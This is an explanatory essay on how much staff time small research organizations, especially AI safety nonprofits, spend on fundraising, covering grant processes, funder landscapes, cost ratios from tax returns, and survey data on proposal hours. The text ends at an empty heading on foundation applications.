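# The staff time small research organizations spend on fundraising, and when another funder is worth it

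## How small research organizations raise money and who does the work

Small research organizations are nonprofits, usually with between two and twenty staff, that live on gifts and grants and have no fundraising department. They exist in many fields and are the norm in AI safety, which tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page, puts the technical side of the field at about 600 full-time staff in 68 organizations, an average of roughly nine each. A few groups are much bigger, so the typical one is probably smaller. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, says in its guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* that most organizations on its job board get most of their money from grants.

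A university has an office that checks budgets and files reports, and a large charity has a team for donors, but at a nine-person institute the director does this work. An organization's fundraising burden is all the staff time and money it spends on finding, winning, reporting on and keeping funding. Some of that burden appears in the accounts as salary. The larger part may be opportunity cost, the value of the work staff would otherwise have done in those hours, which accounts don't record.

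Grants commonly last a year or two, so a director usually knows when the money will run out. Runway is how long an organization can operate on the money it already holds. With $600,000 in the bank and spending of $100,000 a month, it has six months. That is true only if the money is unrestricted, meaning the organization can spend it on anything within its mission (funders often call this general support). Suppose instead that $400,000 of it is a restricted grant for one project, which uses $40,000 of the monthly spending. The other $200,000 then has to cover the remaining $60,000 a month, so the project can run for ten months but the rest of the organization can run for only a little over three.

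### One grant from start to finish

The best-documented way to raise money in AI safety is through Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

Before a small research organization can ask for money, someone has to work out who might give it. Fast Forward's *The Playbook on Tech Nonprofit Fundraising* advises founders to search donor databases, read the lists of supporters on similar organizations' websites, and find out which boards likely donors sit on. This research doesn't bring in money by itself, and much of it never leads to funding.

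Coefficient Giving usually approaches organizations first, though they can also answer one of its open calls. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, a staff member (the "investigator") finds an organization, arranges a conversation, and writes a short memo for senior colleagues before asking for anything detailed. *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, published by Coefficient's farm animal welfare team, gives the fullest account of what applicants go through. The team asks people to send an email before they write a proposal, because writing one without guidance can "feel like a guessing game". It asks for ordinary documents: a budget for the next two years, a list of achievements, and a list of goals with results to measure them by. It may then ask for different goals or another budget. Coefficient's AI teams may do things somewhat differently.

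The investigator then asks why the work would matter, what could go wrong, and what the organization would do with a smaller or larger grant. Coefficient Giving estimates that this stage takes one to three months and around 20 hours of the applicant's time, or four to six months for complex or multi-year commitments. An older version of its web page, from when the funder was called Open Philanthropy, gave 2 to 10 hours. It is hard to tell whether the process became more demanding or the estimate more realistic. The estimate is a funder's guess about applicants' time, and it excludes searching for funders beforehand and managing the grant afterwards.

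The applicant then waits for a decision and payment. Coefficient's internal decision often takes a week or two and rarely requires more from the applicant. In 2024 the median time from approval to payment was 22 days for US nonprofits outside universities and 40 days for those abroad. Other funders are slower. *How to Apply*, from Friends Provident Foundation, a funder outside AI safety, lists six to nine months from first application to award. Waiting takes little staff time, but the organization spends down its reserves in the meantime. A director with six months of money left can't count on a funder that needs nine, even if the fit is good.

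The contract stage depends heavily on where the organization is based. For a US charity, Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* describes little more than a check of the tax authority's database. A foreign nonprofit has to supply founding documents and commonly waits 45 to 90 days. The agreement sets a start date, and the grant can't cover spending before it. There is usually also an end date, when the organization must return any remaining restricted money or ask for an extension. Coefficient typically limits indirect costs, the shared expenses such as rent and accounting, to 15% of direct costs for grantees that aren't universities. On $300,000 of direct project costs, that allows $45,000, which leaves little for staff time spent seeking the next grant. Some funders negotiate much more at this stage. DIV Fund's *What We Fund* describes how the two sides settle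 milestones and a final budget between the decision and the award. The fund then pays as the grantee reaches the milestones.

Coefficient Giving deliberately keeps reporting light. It asks for no formal written report by default, and the grant's investigator contacts grantees about every six months for a call or a short form. When the law requires a report, Coefficient Giving tells grantees to answer only the questions asked, because the answers don't affect renewal.

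Renewing a grant is close to applying a second time. The animal welfare team aims to start the process at least three months before the grant ends, and it asks for a new two-year budget, evidence of what the first grant achieved, and new goals. At least one proposed budget must be no larger than the current one. The director therefore has about 21 months of a two-year grant before starting again, though by then the funder knows the organization. If the team declines to renew a renewable grant, it often pays for one more year at the same level, but it doesn't promise to.

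### What repeats with every funder, and why the director does it

Most of these steps are necessary whatever the size of the grant. To get $50,000 from a new foundation, an organization still has to find it, learn what its staff care about, put the budget in its format, supply legal papers, sign an agreement, track which expenses the money may cover, attend check-ins and ask for more funding when the grant ends. Larger grants mainly bring more thorough questioning, which increases more slowly than the money does. If each took 20 hours, a $2 million grant would bring in $100,000 per hour of work, and a $100,000 grant would bring in $5,000.

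Funders can reduce the fixed part of the time a grant takes. Coefficient Giving makes a few "experimental" grants of up to $300,000 in farm animal welfare that require no budget and only one check-in, but they can't be renewed. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that began giving grants at scale in 2026, offers up to $20,000 through a form that takes about 15 minutes, and $20,000 to $200,000 for new projects through one that takes about 45. But a quick form doesn't much reduce the time spent looking for funders, or the need to find another when a one-off grant ends.

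Directors of small research organizations do the fundraising themselves partly because there is nobody else to do it. Writing for would-be founders in September 2026, Coefficient Giving lists fundraising, hiring and managing among the standard challenges of a startup. Funders also ask questions that the director needs to answer. A grant investigator who asks what the team will do if its main experiment fails is judging the research plan and the person who made it, and a hired fundraiser can only pass the question on.

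There is a little evidence on hiring outside fundraisers. *Diversify funding for AI safety* is a 2024 proposal on Manifund, a website where people post projects for donors to fund. Its author had met grant consultants from the US, the UK and Australia on behalf of PIBBSS, an AI safety research group. The consultants charged up to $6,000 per organization per month, or up to 15% of the money they raised, and they struggled to understand what the group did. The author was proposing their own service as an alternative, so they had some reason to judge the consultants harshly. Still, the top monthly rate comes to $72,000 a year, which is a lot for a nine-person institute when its director would still need to join the calls.

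### Foundations, wealthy individuals and small donors

Foundations employ people to read proposals, so they require a lot of paperwork but are fairly predictable. Applicants have a form to fill in or a named person to contact, and often a date by which they should hear back.

Most wealthy individuals have no application form. Manifund's *Seeding a business which finds grants and High Net Worth Individuals*, another funding pitch from the same website, describes them as needing more time and personal engagement than other donors, and as preferring advice from one another. Getting to know them can take far longer than an application, and they haven't promised to make a decision at the end. In 2026 the obvious people to court are AI company employees with valuable shares. In *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, employees of the leading AI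 labs describe each getting up to 20 cold emails a week from charities and wealth managers. The post advises sending none and becoming "legibly excellent" instead. For a research group, this means fundraising at least overlaps with research, since it consists of doing good work where these employees will see it.

An organization with many small donors spends little time on each and can survive losing any one of them. But reaching them takes steady work on newsletters, campaigns and receipts, and a group that writes technical papers may have few readers to ask. Sites like Manifund reduce that work by collecting proposals in one place. Some 167 projects received about $7 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026, around $42,000 each, though part of that came from grantmakers with budgets of their own. US charities also have a legal reason to want many donors, because they must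 show enough public support to keep their public charity status. Coefficient Giving tells grantees that its grants through certain donor-advised funds count towards that test, while those from Tuna and Moskovitz's own foundation do not.

### Who funds AI safety in 2026

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated November 1, is the most current overview. Its figures are often best guesses from public information, and the 2026 column lists targets and projections.

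| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 | General applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly Tuna and Moskovitz's money | $409M | $1B | No, but open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $60M | $200M | No |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M | No |
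| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund, UK and Sweden | not given | $100M | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared application round for several funders | $0 | $45M | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | $15M | $40M | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | $10M | $20M | No |
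| BlueDot Impact | Training organization | about $0 | $11M | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Berlin foundation program | not given | $10M | Yes |
| Manifund | Public funding platform | $6M | $8M | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Yes |

On these numbers, Coefficient's share falls from about 72% in 2025 to about 54% in 2026. That drop depends on the other projections, some of which are uncertain. Longview took down the page with its $200 million target, and the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Coefficient's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics, so its share of AI safety funding alone could be lower. Some money is also counted twice, when one funder on the list gives through another. Coefficient's giving has clearly grown. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026),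 Alexander Berger reports that it gave $157 million to technical AI safety in 2025, across about 200 grants, up from $46 million in 2024.

The last column matters most to a director with a proposal ready. The six funders that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in total, under 8% of all the money. The rest goes to organizations that a grantmaker has sought out or that answer a specific call. Applying to a call can be quick. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a $10 million call that closed in October 2026, offered grants of mostly $100,000 to $2 million, with a first form that took under an hour and a final decision within eight weeks. But a call helps only the organizations whose work fits it, and getting most of the money depends on already being known to grantmakers.

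The thirteen names also represent fewer than thirteen separate sources of money. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, Tallinn supplied $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29.0 million. Both men also back Lightcone Commons, and BlueDot has a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient. An organization supported by all four of these funders has to maintain four relationships, though the money comes largely from two fortunes. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, writes that he suspects both fortunes depend a good deal on the price of AI companies.

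More donors are on the way. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported Berger's projection of roughly $40 billion a year in new American giving across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Anthropic has since done so, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (2026). A director with one large grant and a year of runway could easily spend most of that year on introductions to donors. Any of these introductions might bring in money or some protection against losing the large grant, but each would take time from research. When is another funder worth that time?

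## What fundraising cost ratios measure and what they leave out

The cost to raise a dollar, a common measure of whether fundraising is worthwhile, is what an organization spent on fundraising divided by what it raised. For an institute that spends $50,000 to raise $1 million, it is five cents. A related figure, the share of spending that goes to fundraising, divides the same $50,000 by the institute's total spending that year. Donors and charity raters like both figures because they can compute them from public tax returns. For a nine-person institute, however, both can leave out most of the director's time.

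### How to compute the ratios

The US tax authority, the IRS, requires charities with at least $200,000 in annual receipts or $500,000 in assets to file a full Form 990. Smaller ones can file a shorter return. Part IX of the full form has separate columns for program, management and fundraising expenses. The cost to raise a dollar is total fundraising expenses (Part IX, line 25, column D) divided by total contributions (Part VIII, line 1h). Fundraising's share of spending is the same total divided by all expenses (Part IX, line 25, column A).

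For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organizations, reported $595,907 in contributions, $22,430 in fundraising expenses and $6,508,701 in total expenses for 2024 (*Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, 2025). It spent 3.8 cents for each dollar raised, and fundraising made up 0.3% of its spending. MIRI paid its officers and key employees $1,173,478 and assigned $5,308 of that, or 0.45%, to fundraising. That percentage of a 2,000-hour work year is about nine hours.

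Nine hours is very little, but it may be accurate. MIRI began the year with $19.7 million in net assets and spent about $5 million more than it took in, so it did not urgently need donations. Its ratio also depends heavily on how much donors gave that year. According to Civic Intelligence, a site that republishes charity data, MIRI reported $23,500 in fundraising expenses and $5.7 million in total revenue for 2018. Fundraising cost 0.4 cents per dollar of total revenue in 2018 and 1.5 cents in 2024, though MIRI spent slightly less on it in 2024.

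Multi-year grants make a single year's ratio even less reliable. The IRS notes in its instructions for the form that under the usual accounting standard, a charity records a multi-year grant at its present value as soon as it receives the award. Suppose an institute spends $30,000 a year on fundraising, receives $100,000 a year in small gifts, and in the first year wins a three-year grant with a present value of $1.4 million. Its cost to raise a dollar is 2 cents that year and 30 cents in each of the next two, though its staff do the same work each year. Over the three years, the cost is about 5 cents.

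The IRS tells charities to count the cost of asking foundations for grants as fundraising, and to split each salary by how the employee spent their time. If someone spends 40% of the year on fundraising, 40% of their salary counts as fundraising. A chief executive's pay normally counts as management, except the share for time spent directly supervising programs or fundraising.

Even a charity that follows these instructions exactly will leave some of its fundraising burden out of the fundraising column. Accounting and the annual report count as management, though funders often want them. The direct costs of a fundraising dinner go elsewhere on the form. As an exception, the cost of winning a grant for research that meets the funder's own specific needs counts as a program expense. An institute that spends weeks answering a funder's request for a particular study could therefore correctly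 report none of that time as fundraising.

Online summaries of tax returns can also mislead by leaving out staff time. ProPublica's page on METR (*Model Evaluation And Threat Research*), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, shows $13.6 million in contributions for 2024 next to "Professional Fundraising Fees $0". That line covers only outside fundraisers, so it would be zero even if METR's leaders had spent hundreds of hours with donors.

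### Benchmarks by method

Most published benchmarks go back to James Greenfield, who ran fundraising at a California hospital. His article *How Fund-Raising Cost Measurements Assist in Hiring Fund-Raising Professionals*, from around 1989, gave a reasonable cost for each fundraising method. His *Reasonable Cost Guidelines for Solicitation Activities* (2002) gave a slightly different list. *Understanding cost per dollar raised*, an undated Canadian article from Hilborn Charity eNews, gives another practitioner's figures.

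| Method | Greenfield, about 1989 | Greenfield, 2002 | Hilborn Charity eNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants from foundations and companies | 20¢ | 20¢ | not given |
| Capital campaigns and other large gifts | 5–10¢ | 10–20¢ | 8–15¢ |
| Gifts in wills and similar plans | 25¢ | 20–30¢ | 3–6¢ |
| Renewing past donors, mainly by mail | 25¢ | 20–25¢ | 40–75¢ |
| Events | 50¢ | 50¢ | 50¢ |
| Finding new donors, mainly by mail | $1.25–1.50 | $1.25–1.50 | $1.00–1.50 |

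The practitioners agree that charities lose money finding new donors by mail and make it back only if those donors keep giving. They disagree widely about how much it costs to raise money through renewals and wills. More recent articles, such as NonProfit PRO's *Is Cost to Raise a Dollar an Important Metric*, still repeat Greenfield's numbers.

These figures are based on little evidence. In the 2002 list, the mail figures came from a trade association, the figure for wills from a 1982 book, and the figure for capital campaigns from an association of fundraising consultants. Greenfield derived the others from his own experience, research and publications. They include the figure most relevant to a research organization, 20 cents for foundation grants.

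Twenty cents per dollar also looks high for a small institute with one large funder. On a $300,000 grant it comes to $60,000, or 600 hours at $100 an hour. Coefficient Giving estimates that an applicant spends 20 hours, which would come to $2,000 at the same rate, or less than one cent per dollar. That estimate covers only the application, and Greenfield may have been thinking of a salaried department whose applications often fail. A director would still be mistaken to budget from either figure. Greenfield also warned that newer charities often spend 50 cents or more per dollar raised in their first two or three years, compared with about 20 cents for an established program.

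Measured figures exist for charities as a whole, but not for each fundraising method. Hager, Pollak and Rooney, in *Variations in Overhead and Fundraising Efficiency Measures*, used 1999 tax returns from 37,819 US charities in the arts, health, education, human services, and environment and animals. The median charity spent 16 cents to raise a dollar. The mean was 24 cents, because a minority spent far more. Charity watchdogs at the time treated 35 cents as the upper limit. The study left out charities that reported no fundraising or event costs, and including them would lower the median.

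Very small charities had the worst ratios. Among those with under $200,000 in revenue, one in ten spent at least 82 cents per dollar raised. The likely reason is fixed costs. A donor database and a newsletter that together cost $20,000 a year come to 20 cents per dollar for a group raising $100,000, but one cent for a group raising $2 million. Hager and colleagues found that size made much less difference above $200,000 in revenue. Most AI safety organizations with several paid staff are above that line, so their size alone doesn't justify a high ratio. Size, age and field together explained little of the variation between charities.

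### Why so many charities report no fundraising costs

The best evidence on how charities report fundraising costs on their tax returns comes from the Nonprofit Overhead Cost Project, which Hager, Pollak, Rooney and Kennard Wing led at the Urban Institute and Indiana University. They analyzed over 250,000 tax returns, surveyed about 1,500 nonprofits and studied nine organizations in depth. The data is more than 20 years old and covers charities in general, so we can't use it to estimate how often AI safety groups make mistakes in reporting these costs.

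In 2000, 37% of nonprofits with at least $50,000 in private contributions reported no fundraising or event costs, according to The NonProfit Times' *Study Finds Reporting Problems In Fundraising*. So did more than 18% of those that raised $5 million or more. A later Scripps Howard count, covered by Nonprofit Quarterly, found that 41% of nonprofits with budgets over $1 million reported no fundraising costs.

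An organization can accurately report zero fundraising costs if volunteers or board members do all the asking, or if a separate "friends of" organization raises the money. Allen, Corradino and McAllister point out in *Financially supported nonprofits and IRS Form 990 expense reporting* (2024) that Form 990 doesn't combine the accounts of legally separate organizations, so the supporting organization reports the fundraising cost and the one it supports reports none. Pollak thought explanations like these accounted for perhaps half of the zeros.

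The nine case studies explain some of the rest. *The Quality of Financial Reporting by Nonprofits* (2004), one of the project's briefs, describes two organizations that had wrongly reported zero fundraising costs. One of them employed a part-time grant writer and sent fundraising mail but recorded all salaries as program expenses. Outside professionals had prepared both returns. Only three of the nine organizations tracked staff time, and only one used the records to divide its costs. Even there, the development officer charged time spent writing grant proposals to whichever program the money was for. At most of the others, one or two people decided once a year, from memory, how everyone had spent their time.

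The case-study organizations also left out the time that top executives and senior program managers spent winning government grants. Nearly all the errors the researchers found understated fundraising and administrative costs.

Hager reported survey results in Nonprofit Quarterly on how nonprofits that applied to foundations classified the cost of writing proposals. About 40% called it management, 25% fundraising and 9% program work, and most of the others split it between categories. For government grants, 48% called it management and only 17% fundraising. Hager suggested that managers often sort costs by who did the work, so a proposal counts as a management cost if the executive director writes it and a program cost if a program manager does.

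A small research organization's cost ratio is especially likely to miss staff time, since everyone who raises its money also has other duties. Suppose a director earns $150,000, spends a fifth of the year fundraising, and raises $1 million. That fundraising costs $30,000 in salary, or three cents per dollar raised. If the bookkeeper records the whole salary as management, the organization appears to have raised the money at no cost. Even the corrected figure includes only pay, not the full opportunity cost of the director's time.

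### The starvation cycle

Charities have a motive to report low fundraising costs. One organization in the case studies planned to change how it divided its expenses because its overhead (administration and fundraising together) looked higher than that of similar groups. A funder had threatened to stop supporting another organization because its overhead was too high.

Gregory and Howard (2009), in *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, argued that this pressure reinforces itself. As NCFP's *The nonprofit starvation cycle* summarizes the argument, funders begin with unrealistic ideas of what it costs to run a nonprofit. Nonprofits respond by misrepresenting their costs and underspending on the systems they need. Funders then take the low reported costs as normal, so the next nonprofit to report accurately looks wasteful. Gregory and Howard, who were consultants at the Bridgespan Group, wrote that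 clients often agreed they needed better systems but wouldn't raise their overhead to pay for them.

Fundraising counts as overhead, so a charity trying to look lean may decide not to hire a fundraiser, which leaves the work to the director. *Getting What We Pay For* (2004), another brief from the Overhead Cost Project, found in its case studies that when an organization had no development director, or an inexperienced one, the chief executive filled the role and neglected some leadership duties. At a literacy agency with expenses of $400,000 a year, the executive director was too involved in preparing grant proposals and financial reports. By contrast, an advocacy organization with $2.2 million in expenses had a proper donor database, a two-person finance staff and reserves worth a year's spending.

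It is hard to tell from these cases how much of the trouble came from pressure over ratios. The three weakest organizations each spent under $1.2 million a year and got about half their money from restricted public funding, which paid little towards overhead. The three strongest each spent over $2 million and had little or no restricted money. A $400,000 agency might be unable to afford a good fundraiser even if donors ignored its ratios.

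Critics also doubt that donors care so much about overhead. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Gifts for You This Fundraising Season* presented research by Peter Frumkin as showing that contributors care more about a charity's focus on its mission than about its efficiency. But in a 2001 survey that Hager and colleagues cite, nearly half of Americans said that how an organization uses its money was the most important information when deciding whether to give. People may tell a pollster this and then give to whatever cause moves them. Still, if a charity believes donors are watching its ratio, it will behave much the same even if they aren't.

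Not all underreporting of fundraising costs is a response to pressure to keep overhead low. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Study Examines Causes Behind Reporting Errors on Federal Tax Returns* reported that charities sometimes hid these costs on purpose, but just as often lacked the resources to track them. Reported overhead at US charities has tended to fall, but the cuts came from administration, and reported fundraising expenses rose. The evidence that low-overhead pressure weakens organizations is therefore better than the evidence that it cuts fundraising in particular.

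Fundraising cost ratios probably put less pressure on AI safety organizations, because most of their money comes from a few grantmakers who know them and are unlikely to rely on tax returns. But limits on indirect costs, such as Coefficient Giving's 15%, can have a similar effect.

### Average and marginal cost

A director deciding whether to approach another funder needs to know the marginal cost of fundraising, which is what the next dollar will cost to raise. A cost ratio gives the average cost, which is the total cost of fundraising divided by all the money raised. Even if a director knew for certain that the institute spent 10 cents to raise a dollar, that figure wouldn't settle the decision.

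The average return on fundraising can be much higher than the return on an additional dollar spent, because organizations usually approach their likeliest donors first. ArtsJournal's *Efficiency in fund raising* (2014) gives the example of arts organizations that raised $8 on average for each dollar they spent on fundraising. It argues that this average can't show whether they should hire more fundraisers, because a new employee would be approaching donors who are harder to persuade.

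In 1986 the economist Richard Steinberg argued that marginal cost should guide the decision and that average ratios don't matter. To see why, suppose a charity that spends F dollars on fundraising raises 1,000 × √F dollars. Each extra dollar it spends then brings in less than the one before.

| Spent on fundraising | Raised | Left for programs | Average cost of a dollar | Cost of the next dollar |
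|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 | 10¢ | 20¢ |
| $90,000 | $300,000 | $210,000 | 30¢ | 60¢ |
| $250,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 | 50¢ | $1.00 |
| $360,000 | $600,000 | $240,000 | 60¢ | $1.20 |

The charity has the most left for its programs when it spends $250,000 on fundraising, the point where raising another dollar costs a dollar. Its average cost there is 50 cents per dollar raised, above the watchdogs' limit of 35 cents. If it stopped at that limit, it would spend $122,500 to raise $350,000, leaving $227,500 for programs, which is $22,500 less. In the table, the charity with the best ratio also has the least to spend on its programs.

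Donors can also misread an average. If someone sends this charity an unexpected $100 and its fundraising budget stays the same, the full $100 goes to programs, rather than $50 going to fundraising.

Steinberg's rule applies to one charity at a time. Rose-Ackerman (1982), in *Charitable Giving and "Excessive" Fundraising*, modeled many charities competing for the same donations. Competition can push up the share of money spent on fundraising even when donors dislike charities that spend heavily on it. If starting a charity is cheap enough, new ones keep entering until the last to arrive spends nearly everything it raises on fundraising. Each charity may be making a sensible choice given what the others do, so a high ratio doesn't prove that its managers are wasteful.

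Organizations can rarely observe marginal cost. A director knows what the institute raised this year, but not what it would have raised with 100 fewer hours of effort. Comparing one year with another doesn't help much, because donors' wealth and the institute's reputation also change. A charity that sends out thousands of letters can mail a random half of its list and compare the results, but a research group that applies to four foundations can't run a similar test, and each application brings in either a large sum or nothing. Average cost requires only two totals, and if it rises for several years in a row, the director has a reason to look into it.

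A reasonable compromise is to calculate the average separately for each source of money. Suppose an institute raises $1 million in a year, spending 60 hours of staff time on one $900,000 grant and 600 hours on raising $100,000 from small donors. At $100 an hour, the grant costs $6,000 to raise and the small donations cost $60,000. The overall average is 6.6 cents per dollar, which would look excellent by any of the benchmarks above. But the grant cost less than a cent per dollar, while the small donations cost 60 cents. If the director did all 660 hours, about a third of a working year, and the institute recorded that time as management, its tax return would show no fundraising cost.

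The 60 cents is an average. The institute may have spent the first 100 hours writing to past supporters, who gave $50,000, at a cost of 20 cents per dollar raised. It would then have spent the other 500 hours finding new donors, who gave the remaining $50,000, at a cost of $1 per dollar raised. In that case, the institute gained nothing this year from the last 500 hours, though it may gain later if the new donors give again.

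The answer also depends on the $100 hourly rate, and a director's time may not be worth that to the institute. Above about $167 an hour, the 600 hours would be worth more than the $100,000 raised.

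## How many hours applications take and how much of a leader's time goes to funders

The examples so far have mostly used invented hours. Researchers have tried to measure real ones, in most detail for academics who apply for government money. Ted von Hippel, an astronomer, wrote for the American Astronomical Society that he started one of the best-known studies after "too many failed proposals" of his own. The figures for charities are less detailed but more recent, and closer to what a small institute faces when it approaches a foundation.

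### Proposals to government research funders

*To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) reports a late 2012 survey of 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists. Each estimated the hours spent on their latest proposal to NASA, the National Institutes of Health or the National Science Foundation, including background reading, data analysis, budgets and letters of support. On average, the lead investigator spent 116 hours and the other investigators together spent 55, for a total of 171 hours, or about 21 working days.

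Academics at large US universities average 11 to 15 hours of research a week during term, so the 116 hours spent on one proposal take up 8 to 11 weeks of their research time. A director who has a staff to manage could also have little time for research. If only ten hours a week are left for it, a 20-hour application takes up two weeks of research time.

For *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (2013), Herbert, Barnett and colleagues surveyed applicants in one round of Australia's main health research grants. Research offices forwarded the survey, and 285 applicants gave usable answers about 632 of the 3,727 proposals. A new proposal took the whole team 38 working days and a resubmitted one took 28, with an overall average of 34. The lead researcher did most of the work, spending 27 of the 38 days on a new proposal. The funder asked for 80 to 120 pages, about nine of which held the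 scientific information that reviewers mainly judge.

Over the whole round, this came to about 550 working years and AU$66 million in salaries. The Walter and Eliza Hall Institute, a major Australian medical research institute, spent less than AU$66 million on its entire staff in 2012 and published 284 papers. The funder accepted 21% of the proposals, so most of the 550 years went into applications it rejected.

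The highest count comes from Austria. For *Can't We Do Better?* (2023), Gerald Schweiger surveyed 63 people from research organizations and 22 from industry who had applied for public energy research grants. Several organizations usually apply together, so he used the median answers to estimate the time a typical proposal takes: 20 days for the lead organization, 12 for each other research partner and 6 for each company. A team of about five organizations would spend 52 days in total. A small institute that joins as a partner can expect to spend about 12.

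Schweiger's figures also show that much of the work is the same whatever the size of the grant. The forms are nearly identical for the different kinds of project. Research partners spent a median of 15 days on proposals for exploratory studies, mostly capped at €200,000, and 10 to 16 days on proposals for other kinds of project, many of them much larger.

### The time behind each funded grant

Someone who wins one proposal in five has to write five, on average, for each grant. The general rule is:

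time per funded grant = time per application ÷ success rate

In the Australian round, the funder reviewed 3,570 proposals and accepted 731, or 20.5%. Dividing 34 days by 0.205 gives about 166 working days of research time for each funded grant. The table shows the same calculation for all three studies, using a success rate of 20% for the American one, roughly the share of proposals the federal agencies were funding.

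| Study | Applicants | Days per proposal | Success rate | Days per funded proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Hippel and von Hippel | US astronomers and psychologists | 21 | 20% | 107 |
| Herbert and colleagues | Australian health researchers | 34 | 20.5% | 166 |
| Schweiger | Austrian energy research teams | 52 | 17% | 306 |

The Austrian success rate comes from a single call in 2018, because the funding agency didn't disclose its other rates. If the true rate were 25%, the last figure would fall to 208 days.

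These are long-run averages, and a small organization may run out of money before its results average out. A researcher who applies once a year, with a 20% chance each time, has a 51% chance of winning nothing in three years. Applying twice a year lowers that to 26% but doubles the work.

Success rates also differ among applicants. Von Hippel and von Hippel looked at 50 people who applied both in 2009–2011 and in 2012. Of the 35 who had won funding in the earlier period, 17 won again, compared with one of the 15 who hadn't. At 171 hours a proposal, that is about 350 hours per grant for the previous winners and over 2,500 for the others, which is more than a year's work. The second figure is too uncertain to plan around because it depends on one person's success, but a gap in this direction is unsurprising. A director probably faces a similar gap when choosing between a funder who already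 knows the institute and one who has never heard of it.

By this rule, a 100-hour application with a 50% chance of success takes 200 hours per grant, the same as a 20-hour application with a 10% chance. An organization can also save time by not applying for grants it is ineligible for. Giving Evidence's *Understanding and reducing the system costs of foundations application processes* (2022) cites research suggesting that a third of applications to British foundations are ineligible. Suppose a charity sends 30 applications of 20 hours each and wins five grants, which works out to 120 hours per grant. If ten of those applications were ineligible, leaving them out would reduce that to 80 hours.

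Work on a failed proposal isn't always wasted, because the applicant can reuse it in another attempt. In Australia, resubmitted proposals took about a quarter less time than new ones but were 36% less likely to succeed. Resubmissions therefore took about 15% more days than new proposals for each one funded, counting the time spent on failures, but the 36% figure is uncertain enough that they may have taken fewer.

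One AI safety funder has paid for some of this lost time. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, acknowledged in its *Grant investigation policy* that its process could take substantial time from an organization's senior staff without leading to a grant. Some of its teams could pay declined applicants up to $2,500 for the first 2 to 10 hours and up to $250 for each further hour. Payment was at the funder's discretion, so applicants couldn't rely on it.

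### Whether extra hours improve the odds

In both the American and the Australian study, people who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to win. Herbert and colleagues estimated that ten more days of the lead researcher's time was associated with a 9% lower chance of success, but their data were also consistent with no effect. They calculated that a survey of that size would probably have detected a benefit of about three percentage points per ten days.

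Neither study was an experiment. A first-time applicant with a weak idea may spend longer on the proposal than a famous professor does, which would hide any benefit of the extra time. So the result doesn't show that a director could cut an application from 100 hours to 20 without harm, but it does suggest that the last two weeks of polishing helps very little.

Applicants are also bad at guessing which of their proposals will win. Herbert and colleagues asked researchers with several proposals to rank them by merit, then looked at pairs in which one won and the other lost. The higher-ranked proposal won in 82 pairs and lost in 92. Directors who know a grantmaker personally may guess better, but they have less reason for confidence when a panel of strangers decides.

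Writing a proposal can be useful even if it fails. Von Hippel and von Hippel asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements about such benefits from 1 to 7. Psychologists averaged 5.2 and astronomers 4.7. Respondents agreed more that proposals sharpened their scientific thinking than that they led to collaborations or helped to train students. But people who spent more hours didn't report more benefit. I doubt a small institute learns much from putting the same research plan into a fifth funder's format.

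### How far to trust the hours

Steven Hill, who blogs about research policy, objected when the 171-hour figure began to appear in the British press. In *How long does it take to write a research grant application?*, he points out that the respondents were recalling work from months or years earlier, and that people are unreliable at recalling even their own hours. The lead investigators also had to guess their colleagues' hours. Their answers ranged from 10 to 1,000 hours for themselves and from 0 to 6,000 for everyone else.

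A few huge answers like these pull up an average. If nine people spend 50 hours each and the tenth spends 1,000, the mean is 145 hours and the median is 50. The mean is the right figure for estimating the total time a country spends on proposals, but the median is more useful to a director planning one application. Hill found that the median for lead investigators was about 100 hours, or 12 days, close to the median of 10 days in a 2006 study for the UK research councils.

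Some answers to Schweiger's Austrian survey were so high that he suspected people had given hours when it asked for days. He wrote to 30 respondents, and of the 16 who replied, one admitted doing so and another couldn't remember. Removing the extreme answers left the medians unchanged, which is a good reason to prefer medians in a survey this small.

The Australian study has the best design of the three. It surveyed applicants soon after the deadline, while their memories were fresh, and before they knew the results, so disappointment could not lead them to exaggerate. Respondents had the same success rate as other applicants. Herbert and colleagues think their total is, if anything, too low, because it leaves out administrators' time and proposals that researchers started but never submitted. Older surveys in the same field found that each proposal took 20 to 30 days in Australia and 23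 in Canada.

These studies suggest that a full proposal to a government research funder takes between two and about ten working weeks of staff time, though the ten-week figure is for a whole Austrian team of about five organizations. The time depends on the country, the form and the number of partners, but the studies aren't good enough to separate the effects of each.

### Applications to foundations

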